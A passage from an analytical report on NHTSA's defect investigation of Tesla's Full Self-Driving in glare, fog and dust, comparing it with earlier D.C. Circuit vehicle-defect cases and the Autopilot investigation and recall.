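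Judge Leventhal, who had written the *Wheels* opinion, dissented in part. He would have let GM try to show that the failures were harmless, but he found its prediction unconvincing because it relied on 64 confirmed failures, only two of which had led to accidents, when sales of replacement parts implied thousands of failures. He thought the manufacturer should be responsible for collecting better data, because it could do so through its dealers. Tesla can collect data directly from its cars but admits it couldn't identify all the relevant crashes, so a judge who followed Leventhal would probably be sceptical of a low crash count from Tesla.

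Later in 1977, the D.C. Circuit went further in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, a case about engine fires. Fuel could leak from a badly fitted plug in some GM carburetors, and GM knew of at least 665 fires. GM predicted no more than three further injuries, but the court said that even an "exceedingly small" number was unreasonable when the defect was so dangerous. The court also noted that NHTSA had accepted an earlier GM forecast of declining failures, which proved wholly inaccurate. Tesla might likewise argue that its newer software has made future crashes unlikely, and a court would have reason to ask for evidence from the road.

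GM conceded the defect in the carburetor case and effectively did so in *Pitman Arms*, but Tesla presumably would not. These decisions therefore help NHTSA prove that a defect is dangerous, but not that one exists. A driver assistance system that stops detecting the car ahead at highway speed without warning the driver would very likely pose an unreasonable risk. NHTSA would probably find it harder to prove that a defect in the car was the cause.

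### X-cars: why the government lost

NHTSA alleged that the rear wheels of GM's 1980 X-cars, a family of compacts that included the Chevrolet Citation, locked too early under braking, which could make the car spin. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the agency wanted a $4 million fine and a complete recall of the 1980 models.

GM won after 113 days of trial, and again on appeal in the D.C. Circuit in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988), although the government seemed to have plenty of evidence. NHTSA had received more than 4,000 complaints that it was prepared to classify as probable cases of early rear-wheel lock-up. Twelve drivers testified, and internal documents showed that GM's staff had worried about the brakes before the cars went on sale.

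Cars skid for many reasons, including ice, worn tyres and hard braking, and 82.5% of the reported skids happened on wet, snowy or icy roads. The judges agreed that drivers couldn't reliably tell whether the brakes had caused a particular skid. Together, GM and NHTSA had tested 302 X-cars and 528 competing cars, and found nothing unusual about the X-cars' braking. The number of complaints was also suspect, because NHTSA had given television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control. An estimated 53 million people saw it, and more reports of skidding arrived in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years.

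The D.C. Circuit left NHTSA with the burden of proving that the car, rather than the driver or the road, had caused the skidding, because a skid is not itself evidence of a defect in the way a broken wheel is.

A crash in sun glare is more like a skid than a broken wheel, since the driver, the sun and the road can all contribute to it. If NHTSA argued only that Teslas using FSD crash in glare, Tesla could reasonably blame those other factors. But the agency alleges that FSD fails to notice poor visibility and warn the driver, which should be easier to prove. The X-car drivers could offer only their impressions, but here NHTSA can use the car's logs to check whether and when an alert appeared, and video to check how poor the view had become.

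NHTSA would still need a standard for how early an alert should come. The X-car case depended on when a driver would expect the wheels to lock, and nobody could define that precisely. "Timely" is just as vague unless the agency ties it to something measurable, such as how long drivers take to respond or how early competing systems warn them. If competing systems warn drivers no earlier, Tesla could use the comparison in its defense, as GM did.

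*X-cars* also limits the value of internal documents such as "Radar Saves Us". The trial judge wrote that GM's papers might have corroborated a defect if the government had proved one, but without that proof they showed only that engineers hadn't yet invented perfect brakes.

### The 2016 guidance on distracted drivers

NHTSA (2016) explained in an enforcement guidance bulletin how it would apply these decisions to automated technology. It interprets them in its own favour in several places. For example, it considers a software hazard with a known cause to be a defect even if the software has never failed on the road. If Tesla's test data showed that the detection system regularly misses a low sun, NHTSA could rely on that without counting crashes. A court might not go so far, because one of the cases NHTSA cites for this reasoning, the carburetor decision, involved hundreds of fires that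 had already happened.

NHTSA also wrote that a design may pose an unreasonable risk if it doesn't guard against reasonably foreseeable distraction or error. It gave the example of an electronic gear lever that doesn't let drivers feel which gear they have chosen. Some drivers will get out believing the car is in park. The manufacturer should expect this mistake and provide an effective warning, or stop the car from moving when the driver's door opens.

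Its next example is closer to FSD. NHTSA wrote that a "semi-autonomous driving system" may also be an unreasonable risk if it lets the driver give up control but doesn't adequately allow for a distracted driver having to take it back. A Tesla that drives into glare while its driver is looking at the navigation map fits this description well. On this view, telling drivers to pay attention isn't enough if the manufacturer can foresee that some won't.

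The bulletin doesn't have the force of law, and NHTSA was careful to write "may". Some of its legal support is also weaker than it looks. NHTSA cites *Pitman Arms* for the rule that a systematic defect in a class of vehicles is on its face an unreasonable risk, but the passage comes from Leventhal's partial dissent. The majority agreed with much of his opinion without saying which parts. NHTSA also cites a 1978 case about Ford's windscreen wipers to list loss of visibility among the hazards that automatically make a defect safety-related, but a court might not treat a camera's view the same way as a driver's.

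### Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars

ODI has counted nine crashes among an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, or about 2.8 per million. That rate is far lower than those in the older cases. In *Wheels*, 436 reported failures came to about 2,200 per million trucks. In *X-cars*, GM and NHTSA had received 124 skidding complaints about 611,651 cars before the television publicity, or about 200 per million, and the government still lost.

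However, the older figures include every reported broken wheel or skid, whether or not the vehicle hit anything, while ODI's figure includes only crashes. The equivalent of a broken wheel is a missed warning. If FSD fails to detect glare on an empty road, nothing happens and the driver may never know, so there could be thousands of missed warnings for each crash. NHTSA could estimate how many there were from the error counts it has asked Tesla for. The crash count is more relevant to how dangerous the missed warnings are.

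Dividing by the number of cars creates another problem, because some owners seldom use FSD and most driving happens in good visibility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Teslas have driven 5 billion miles on FSD and had nine crashes in poor visibility. The result depends heavily on how many of those miles the crashes are compared with:

| Miles counted | Total miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
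| All FSD miles | 5 billion | 556 million |
| Poor visibility only, if it makes up 1% of miles | 50 million | 5.6 million |
| Poor visibility only, if it makes up 0.1% of miles | 5 million | 556,000 |

The same nine crashes could therefore indicate a very rare problem or a fairly common one. The count may also be too low, since Tesla couldn't identify every relevant crash. A simple ratio also gives a crash that dented a bumper the same weight as the fatal crash in Arizona.

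The most useful denominator would be the miles driven with FSD engaged while the cameras' view was poor, broken down by road type and speed. Investigators could then compare FSD with manually driven Teslas in the same conditions. Both groups would have the same cameras recording the glare, and the cars would be similar in age and safety equipment. The monthly mileage that NHTSA requested isn't broken down by visibility.

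This comparison could still be skewed by drivers' choices about when to use FSD. Cautious drivers may turn it off when glare becomes severe, so the hardest miles would be counted as manual driving and FSD would look better than it is. Drivers who distrust their own eyesight in glare may turn it on, which would have the opposite effect. Tesla could check by looking at when drivers turn FSD on and off.

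### Who is responsible in glare

NHTSA could build a strong case around the warning alone. Tesla gave FSD a system for detecting poor visibility, evidently because the cameras' view is sometimes too poor. In the July letter, NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation", so a system that misses them fails in ordinary use. Because the same software runs in many cars, a flaw in it is systematic, which Leventhal distinguished from the occasional "lemon" that any factory produces. *Wheels* also allows a court to weigh safety against cost, and a software fix, if it is enough, would cost far less per car than a new wheel.

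Tesla would first point to the driver, whom it requires to pay attention at all times. Unlike a crack in a Cadillac's steering, fog or a low sun is visible to the driver. Tesla could argue that a driver who carries on without extra care has ignored a danger that was obvious without an alert. People driving by hand also crash in glare, as the earlier collision at the Arizona site suggests.

Tesla could also cite NHTSA's record. As the D.C. Circuit recounted in *X-cars*, the agency once received more than 23,000 reports of Ford automatic transmissions slipping from park into reverse. It settled without a recall, partly because a defect was hard to prove. The appeals judges who upheld the settlement noted that the interaction between driver and vehicle seemed to be a critical factor.

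The argument about obvious danger is persuasive for thick fog but much less so for glare, because drivers who see the sun can't tell how much it impairs the cameras. Someone wearing sunglasses with the visor down may have a good view of the road and reasonably assume that the car does too. The driver has even less reason to expect a failure if FSD has handled the same sunset every evening for a month. A dust cloud may be obvious but leave too little time to react.

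Drivers clearly cause some crashes. In July 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board confirmed that a driver had overridden FSD in a different fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). A missing alert would be a poor explanation for a crash in which the driver had deliberately taken over.

For the nine crashes, Tesla would have a stronger argument about causation than about duty. A driver's duty to watch the road doesn't remove the manufacturer's duty to plan for foreseeable inattention, which is also why misuse mattered in the Autopilot investigation. But Tesla could argue that some of these drivers would have crashed even with an earlier alert. To answer that, NHTSA would need the timing of each crash, the driver's behaviour and the distance to the obstacle. The answer may differ from crash to crash, and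 if Tesla were right about even three or four of the nine, the agency's case would be noticeably weaker.

### Tesla's claim that FSD is safer overall

Tesla also defends FSD with its overall record. The company wrote in one of the posts in NHTSA's July letter that using FSD where available "makes it even safer". According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, Musk and other executives have repeatedly claimed that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers.

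A 2026 Reuters investigation, summarised by Carscoops, found that Tesla had reached this figure by comparing two different kinds of crash. For cars with FSD, Tesla counted only crashes in which an air bag deployed, but for everyone else it used the total US crash rate, including minor collisions in which none did.

Comparing one technology's air bag crashes with all of another's crashes can make the first look safer when it isn't. Suppose a group of cars has ten crashes in a million miles, and the air bags deploy in two of them. If we count only those two for the "new" technology but all ten for the "old" one, the new technology appears five times safer, even though the cars are the same. A fair comparison would count only air bag crashes for both.

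Reuters also pointed out that the average American car is much older than the average Tesla, and that newer cars of every make have features that help prevent crashes. Part of Tesla's apparent advantage could therefore come from features such as automatic emergency braking, which works whether or not FSD is on.

Drivers supervise FSD and take over when it makes a mistake, so the safety record reflects the car and the driver together, not FSD alone. If a driver sees a stopped truck in the glare and brakes in time, there is no crash to count. A good combined record is valuable, but it can't show that the car warns drivers properly, because attentive drivers may be compensating for missing warnings.

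Tesla has made similar claims in Europe. Shortly after the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in 2026, a Tesla policy manager reportedly told Swedish regulators that the system could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. Those figures were based on US data and the assumption that a Tesla using FSD would replace every vehicle. The Swedish Transport Agency responded that it would "look behind headline figures".

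RDW's approval is better evidence for Tesla than the ten-times claim because the regulator examined the system before approving it. But outsiders can't check what the regulator saw. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reported in September that the Dutch file is sealed.

In June 2026, Democratic Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's safety claims or requested the crash data behind them. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla about the "even safer" post but did not request the calculation behind the ten-times figure.

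The criticisms show that Tesla has exaggerated, but they don't show that FSD is dangerous. An attentive driver with FSD could well be safer than the same driver without it, because the system doesn't get tired or look at a phone.

### Whether a good average excuses a specific failure

Even if Tesla could prove with fair data that FSD halves crashes, that would not justify failing to fix a problem that causes more crashes in glare. In another invented example, people driving by hand have 1,000 crashes over some distance, 10 of them in glare. With FSD they have 500 over the same distance, 40 of them in glare. FSD halves the total but quadruples the crashes in glare. If Tesla can reduce the 40 to 10 without affecting anything else, the total falls to 470.

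Most of the older cases support the same conclusion. GM lost *Pitman Arms* even though the Cadillacs had covered 24 billion miles with no documented injury from a broken pitman arm. In the carburetor case, the judges didn't ask whether the cars were safer than average apart from the fires.

*X-cars* gives Tesla some support. GM showed that its cars had fewer accidents than various competitors' cars, and the trial judge ruled that they posed no unreasonable risk even if the brakes were defective. NHTSA objected that driver error causes most accidents, so a rare brake problem would barely affect the totals. The D.C. Circuit called the arguments on this point "substantial" and left them for another case, because it had already decided that the government hadn't proved a defect. The same objection applies to glare, which is present for only a small part of most people's driving.

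The overall record becomes more relevant if a remedy would make it worse. The X-car judge thought that correcting the rear brakes would make the front wheels lock earlier, lengthen stopping distances and leave drivers no better off. Tesla could argue that a more sensitive detector would produce so many false alarms that drivers would stop using FSD and lose its benefits. That concern is legitimate, but Tesla would also have to show that neither a better classifier nor a lower speed when the cameras are uncertain could solve the problem.

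## The Autopilot investigation and its recall

NHTSA's earlier investigation of Autopilot ended in a recall, so it is a useful guide to how the FSD case might develop. ODI opened the Autopilot investigation in August 2021 because Teslas using the system had repeatedly hit stopped emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 without accepting NHTSA's analysis. Four months later, ODI opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked, which appears to be still open.

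### Crashes at emergency scenes

When ODI opened preliminary evaluation PE21020 on 13 August 2021, it knew of 11 crashes since January 2018 in which a Tesla had struck a vehicle at a scene with police, firefighters or other first responders. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) reports 17 injuries and one death in these crashes. In all 11, the driver was using Autopilot or Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, the part of Autopilot that controls speed, as the car approached the scene. The investigation covered an estimated 765,000 cars from model years 2014 to 2021.

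Most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes marked with flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. NHTSA (2021) had counted 12 crashes by 31 August, when it sent Tesla an information request. It asked how Tesla's software detected flashing lights, reflective vests and vehicles parked at an angle to shield a scene, and how low light affected detection.

ODI's opening document also covered the methods Tesla used to monitor and enforce driver engagement. In the August letter, NHTSA asked how long drivers could go without touching the wheel, what warnings they then got, and what the car did if nobody took over. It also asked whether drivers could use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and if so, why. These questions gradually became the main subject of the investigation over the next two years.

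Tesla meanwhile sent out an update to help Autopilot detect emergency lights. *Tesla Submits Partial Response In NHTSA Probe But It's Confidential* (Mihalascu, 2021) reports that NHTSA asked in October 2021 why the company hadn't treated this as a recall. NHTSA would ask Tesla a similar question about its visibility updates three years later. Also in October 2021, Tesla answered part of NHTSA's August letter and requested confidentiality for the whole submission.

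The National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate and make recommendations but can't regulate, had raised the driver problem even earlier. In 2017 it recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for and find better ways to check that drivers were paying attention. As Mihalascu reports, the board complained in October 2021 that Tesla was the only manufacturer that hadn't replied.

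### Hands on the wheel

ODI upgraded the case to engineering analysis EA22002 on 8 June 2022. By then it had added six crashes and removed one, in which the parked vehicle had been out of traffic with its lights off. That left 16 crashes with emergency or road maintenance vehicles, all on controlled-access highways.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the document supporting the upgrade, reports that in crashes with video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds before impact. A car at 65 mph covers about 230 metres in that time, more than twice the distance an alert driver needs to react and stop. Yet in the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact.

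In all 11 crashes, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel. Only two of the drivers had received an attention alert in the five minutes before the crash, and four had received none since they last switched Autopilot on. Most of these drivers seem to have been doing what Tesla's monitoring required, but that wasn't enough to prevent the crashes. The system can detect a hand on the wheel even when the driver is looking at something else.

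Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of the 16 crashes. Forward collision warnings sounded in most of them, but only immediately before impact. This is the closest similarity to the FSD crashes, where ODI also found alerts that came too late to be useful.

ODI had also looked closely at 191 crashes of all kinds. It set aside 85 because of outside factors, such as another driver's actions, or because there was too little evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver had responded too little or too late. In about a quarter, the main factor seemed to be the driver's use of the system in conditions that Tesla's manual warned about, including rain, snow, ice and poor visibility.

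NHTSA wrote that driver misuse doesn't necessarily rule out a defect in the system, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable. The agency thus answered Tesla's most likely defense in advance, with reasoning similar to what the D.C. Circuit had accepted for overloaded trucks.

NHTSA's next information request, sent on 18 August 2022, was mostly about drivers. NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla for the evidence behind how long a driver could go hands-free before a warning, and asked what role the driver-facing cabin camera played. It also asked whether any driver who crashed had used a device to defeat the monitoring, and how Tesla calculated the crash rates in its published safety reports. It did not repeat the question about crash rates in the July 2026 letter about FSD.

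In July 2023 NHTSA asked Tesla to update its answers. Since 2016 the agency had opened 40 special investigations into crashes of Teslas suspected of using driver assistance, with 20 deaths reported, according to Claims Journal's *US Agency Seeks Updated Responses from Tesla in Autopilot Probe*.

ODI opened the engineering analysis as "Autopilot & First Responder Scenes" and closed it as "Autopilot System Driver Controls", a change that shows how far the subject of the case had moved.

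### How ODI sorted 956 crashes

ODI reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It examined 446 of them in detail, using video, data logs and event data recorders, which store a car's speed and driver inputs around a crash. For the other 510, which it collected through the SGO between August 2022 and August 2023, it relied mostly on Tesla's written narratives. It had video and logs for only some of these, and assigned a confidence level to each assessment it made without them. The counts in the table come from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

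| ODI's finding | Detailed review | SGO review | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled the steering by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta crash | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Not enough evidence | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
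| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |

ODI based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the top three rows. It excluded slightly more than half of the crashes it had reviewed, including 15 of the 28 fatal crashes that didn't involve FSD Beta. A count of every crash with alleged Autopilot use will therefore be much higher than ODI's.

ODI also counted FSD Beta crashes separately, and had 75 by the end of August 2023, more than a year before it opened the visibility case. It hasn't published how many of them happened in glare, fog or dust. The count doesn't include the fatal crash in Arizona, which happened three months later.

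NHTSA wrote that the two reviews led to similar conclusions, but the mix of crashes differed considerably. Frontal crashes made up 57% of the relevant crashes in the detailed review and 31% in the SGO review, while slippery-road crashes rose from 21% to 43%. These differences more likely come from the different ways ODI found the two sets of crashes than from changes in the roads within a year, so neither mix reliably shows how Autopilot crashes usually happen.

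### Late reactions and cancelled steering

All 14 deaths in the 467 crashes occurred in frontal crashes. For 109 of the frontal crashes, ODI could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The estimate was at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in eight. Under the stopping assumptions used earlier, five seconds of visibility is enough for a driver at 65 mph to react and stop with some distance to spare.

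These times probably overstate slightly how long drivers had to react, because an investigator watching the video knows that a crash is coming, while a driver who sees a truck far ahead needs a moment to realise that it isn't moving. Still, most drivers used very little of the time they had. In 82% of 135 crashes with suitable data, drivers braked less than one second before impact or not at all, and in 78% they steered that late or not at all.

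NHTSA gives two examples from 2023. In Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, and someone died. In North Carolina, another Model Y hit and seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. The agency concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the danger in time to avoid either crash or at least reduce its severity.

Drivers accidentally cancelled Autopilot's steering when they turned the wheel hard enough, but its cruise control stayed on. The car then held its speed while drifting out of its lane, and a driver who thought Autopilot was still steering had no reason to correct it. Engineers call this kind of mistake about which functions are on "mode confusion". In the detailed review, 43 of the 55 crashes that followed an accidental cancellation came less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

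On slippery roads, the car usually left its lane almost as soon as it lost grip, and often hit a barrier. Tesla advised against using Autopilot in those conditions, but drivers could still use it.

### What the crash counts could not show

This evidence did not give ODI a crash rate. Tesla learns of crashes through the car's mobile connection, which a crash can destroy, and it generally receives data only when an air bag or a similar explosive device fires. NHTSA calculated that air bags deployed in only 18% of police-reported US crashes in 2021. Tesla, and therefore ODI, may have been unaware of many less severe Autopilot crashes and even some severe ones.

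Most competitors rely on customers to report crashes, so they may miss even more than Tesla does. Comparing crash counts could therefore make Tesla look worse just because it collects more data. ODI accepted this and based its argument on the circumstances of the crashes, such as how long the hazard was visible and what the driver did.

This was a sensible way around the problem, but it didn't show that drivers using Autopilot run into parked fire engines while looking at their phones more often than people driving by hand do. ODI showed that many of the Autopilot crashes were avoidable and that Tesla's checks on drivers hadn't prevented them. That may well be enough for a defect finding, since a manufacturer has to plan for foreseeable inattention however often it causes crashes in other cars.

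### Evaluations and other manufacturers' cars

Within a month of opening the case, NHTSA wrote to 12 other manufacturers about their Level 2 systems. ODI staff and human factors specialists later tried Autopilot and competing systems. They compared how much steering, braking and acceleration each system could apply, where it would work, what it could detect, how it kept drivers engaged, how easily drivers could switch it on, and what it was called.

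One difference was how the systems responded when a driver nudged the wheel. The other systems paused their lane-keeping and then resumed it. Autopilot resisted the nudge and switched its steering off if the driver pushed harder. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. That seems plausible, because a driver who loses automated steering after each correction will probably learn to leave the wheel alone.

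The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver isn't in control. Competitors tended to use words such as "assist" or "team".

ODI concluded that Tesla was "an industry outlier" because it combined a permissive system with weak checks on the driver. Other manufacturers might have had one of these but not both. NHTSA gave no measurements for this comparison, such as how long each car let a driver look away, so outsiders can't judge how large the difference was.

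### A recall without agreement

From 16 October to 4 December 2023, NHTSA held a series of meetings with Tesla about the agency's tentative conclusions and its expectation of a voluntary recall. Tesla decided to recall the cars on 5 December and filed the paperwork on 12 December.

Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that it was acting "in the interest of resolving" the case and "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It still had to describe a defect, and wrote that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The recall covered every US car with any version of Autosteer built up to 7 December 2023, a total of 2,031,220 vehicles, compared with ODI's last estimate of 830,000.

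NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the engineering analysis, treats this filing as consistent with the agency's own findings, although Tesla had explicitly said it disagreed. Because Tesla recalled the cars voluntarily, NHTSA never had to make a formal defect decision or defend its reasoning in court. The case is a precedent for how NHTSA and Tesla negotiate, but it settled no legal question that would bind either of them over FSD.

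Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air update, which it began sending out on or shortly after the day it filed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides the update into five parts.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that the steering has switched off | An optional setting lets drivers start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, overriding the steering also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
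| Autopilot works on roads other than highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after the driver switches it on |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car can use a cabin camera |
| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the centre screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

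Tesla did not limit Autopilot to highways, although it told NHTSA in the same filing that it had designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, except when it operated with Tesla's city-streets feature. ODI had described a mismatch between weak checks and a permissive system. Tesla addressed the weak checks by asking more of the driver, but it left the system's capabilities mostly unchanged.

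### Why NHTSA doubted the remedy

ODI closed the engineering analysis on 25 April 2024, describing a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do. The same day it opened recall query RQ24009 to find out whether the remedy had closed that gap. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, none of which had caused a known injury.

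The 20 crashes included nine frontal crashes, six on slippery roads and five after accidental overrides, so the update hadn't eliminated any of the three types ODI had identified. But no recall of this kind could prevent every crash, and without mileage figures nobody could tell from 20 crashes whether such crashes had become rarer.

NHTSA's Vehicle Research and Test Center covered the cabin camera and compared the warnings with and without the recall update. It couldn't identify any difference in when the warnings began. A driver who blocked the camera might therefore get no earlier warning than before the recall. The result doesn't apply when the camera has a clear view of the driver.

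The single-pull setting was also optional. Owners of existing cars had to turn it on in a menu, and the test centre found that drivers could change it while driving. Owners who don't know they are prone to mode confusion have little reason to look for a setting that prevents it. NHTSA asked Tesla why it hadn't made the setting the default and how many drivers were using it.

After releasing the remedy, Tesla also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that takes place just after Autopilot starts. NHTSA didn't say whether this made the monitoring stricter or more lenient. A manufacturer can legitimately adjust software in response to experience, but owners can't count on a software remedy staying the same, as they can with a replacement brake part.

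NHTSA's remaining concern was two updates that Tesla had left out of the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes from hydroplaning, when a film of water lifts the tyres off the road. The other dealt with cars entering turn-only lanes at high speed. Both seemed related to crashes ODI had investigated, and the agency had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall. It wanted to know why Tesla hadn't included the updates. Their omission mattered because a recall legally requires the manufacturer to notify owners and report progress, while an ordinary update doesn't.

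In its letter of 6 May 2024, NHTSA asked for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy, and for the details of every crash since the recall. Those figures could make it possible to compare crash rates before and after the remedy. The comparison would need care, because drivers may have changed how often and where they used Autopilot when the warnings became stricter. A fall in crashes per car could just mean that people used it less.

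### Where the recall query stands

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 vehicles, or 98.8% of those recalled, had received the update by the end of 2025. This rate measures delivery, so a car counts as remedied even if its owner never turned on an optional setting.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 1 July 2024. In October 2025, when NHTSA opened its separate case about FSD and traffic violations, CBT News' *Tesla faces new U.S. safety probe over FSD software* still listed Autopilot among the subjects under investigation. No closing document for RQ24009 had been found by early December 2026. The query is probably still open, though NHTSA is slow to post documents and may already have closed it.

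If ODI's review of the remedy is still open, it has now lasted 31 months, longer than the 28 months between the opening of the original investigation and the recall. It is still not publicly known whether stricter warnings made Autopilot drivers safer.

### The two cases side by side

The table compares the Autopilot case with the FSD visibility case as it stood on 5 December 2026.

| | Autopilot | FSD in poor visibility |
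|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 11 crashes at emergency scenes | 4 crashes in glare, fog or dust |
| Alleged failure | Weak checks on driver attention for such a capable system | Failure to detect that the cameras can't see well enough and to warn the driver in time |
| Crashes at the upgrade | 16 at emergency or roadwork scenes, plus a wider review of 191 | 9, plus 6 incidents still under review |
| Crashes in the final analysis | 467 out of 956 reviewed | No final analysis yet |
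| Deaths | 14 | 1 |
| Vehicles at opening | 765,000 | 2,410,002 |
| Vehicles at the upgrade | 830,000 | 3,203,754 |
| Vehicles recalled | 2,031,220 | None |
| Preliminary evaluation | 13 August 2021 to 8 June 2022 (299 days) | 17 October 2024 to 18 March 2026 (517 days) |
| Upgrade to recall | 552 days, to 12 December 2023 | No recall after 262 days |
| Engineering analysis closed | 25 April 2024, after 687 days | Open |
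| Remedy | Over-the-air update with more driver monitoring and clearer alerts | None under a recall; Tesla began developing its own update in June 2024 |

The Autopilot investigation took just under 10 months to reach an engineering analysis and another 18 to reach a recall. The FSD investigation took 17 months to reach an engineering analysis. If its second step takes exactly as long as Autopilot's did, a recall would come on 21 September 2027. This date is not a forecast, since one earlier case can't establish a normal duration and the FSD investigation may not lead to a recall at all.

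The FSD investigation may move at a different pace from the Autopilot one. It could be faster because ODI has far fewer crashes to review and its allegation is already specific. But ODI took 106 days after the upgrade to send Tesla its questions, compared with 71 in the Autopilot case, and answers about image classifiers and training data may take longer to analyse than records of whether a driver braked.

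Talks about an Autopilot recall began 16 months after the upgrade and lasted seven weeks, and the dates became public through the recall filing. Similar talks about FSD could be under way for some time without any sign of them in NHTSA's public file.

### Inattentive drivers and blinded cameras

The cases differ most in what went wrong before the crash. In a typical frontal Autopilot crash, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for several seconds, so ODI concentrated on why the driver wasn't attentive. In the FSD case, ODI is asking why the car didn't detect that its cameras' view had failed. A driver might be watching the road with both hands on the wheel and still not know that the cameras no longer detect the car ahead.

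More reminders to pay attention would help only some of those drivers. If a driver could see a stopped car eight seconds ahead but the cameras could detect it only one second ahead, an attentive driver would have time to brake, and the Autopilot remedy, if it worked, would be useful. But if glare hid the stopped car from both the driver and the cameras until two seconds before impact, neither the driver nor the software could stop the Tesla in time at 65 mph. It would need to have slowed down or warned the driver before the stopped car came into view.

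ODI's measure of how long a hazard was visible is harder to apply to FSD than to Autopilot. In the Autopilot investigation, ODI could mostly judge from the video when a person would have seen the fire engine. But a camera image washed out by a sunset doesn't show what the driver could see through the windscreen, perhaps with sunglasses on. ODI would need separate estimates for the driver and the cameras, and it may have little evidence for the driver's.

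The two problems can also make each other worse, which is presumably why ODI's July 2026 questions covered driver monitoring as well as cameras.

The slippery-road crashes are a better precedent for the FSD case than the crashes into fire engines that made the Autopilot case famous. In those 145 slippery-road crashes, the system kept operating in conditions that Tesla advised against until the car lost control, which is quite close to driving into fog with cameras that can't cope with it. Tesla addressed hydroplaning with an update outside the recall, and ODI later questioned that decision. Tesla has also handled FSD's visibility problem through updates outside a recall so far, so it can expect a similar question if it proposes a remedy that leaves out some of those updates.

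Tesla's own recall filing also bears on the FSD case. Among the risks, the company listed drivers not recognising that the feature is operating in conditions that limit it. When such conditions degrade Autosteer, Tesla wrote, the car may warn the driver "with visual and audible alerts", slow down or tell the driver to intervene. The following year, Tesla removed the chime from FSD's "degraded" alert. Autosteer and FSD are different products, so this isn't strictly a contradiction, but Tesla would have to explain why it used sound in one and not the other.

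### Hundreds of crashes and nine

The Autopilot case has 467 crashes and the FSD case has nine, partly because the cases have reached different stages. When ODI upgraded the Autopilot case, it had 16 crashes of the kind that had prompted the investigation. It counted hundreds after it began looking at any Autopilot crash involving an inattentive or confused driver. ODI could broaden the FSD case similarly, for instance to crashes in heavy rain or at night, but so far the allegation has narrowed.

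ODI had more crashes to examine in the Autopilot investigation than it has now, so it could estimate more precisely how common a pattern was. It found that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of 109 crashes, or 54%. If those crashes were a random sample, the true share would probably lie between 45% and 63%. If ODI had found the same thing in five of nine crashes, the range would be roughly 21% to 86%, too wide to support much of a conclusion about what usually happens.

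The Autopilot crashes also pointed to the same weakness in many circumstances, across every model and hardware version. ODI discarded more than half of the 956 crashes, and Tesla could attribute a few to other causes, without much effect on the overall pattern. The Full Self-Driving investigation has only nine crashes, so excluding even a few could weaken the pattern. ODI therefore depends far more on the results of Tesla's tests, and of any it runs itself, than it did in the Autopilot case.

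## How the engineering analysis can end

ODI can close the FSD visibility case, Tesla can recall the cars, or NHTSA can order Tesla to recall them. NHTSA orders recalls so rarely that the case will most likely end with ODI closing it or Tesla filing a recall itself, perhaps under pressure.

### Closure without a recall

ODI closes an investigation when it decides the evidence doesn't justify further work. It publishes its reasons, and the manufacturer doesn't have to do anything. ODI has closed at least three Tesla investigations this way, all at the preliminary evaluation stage, and it can close an engineering analysis on similar grounds.

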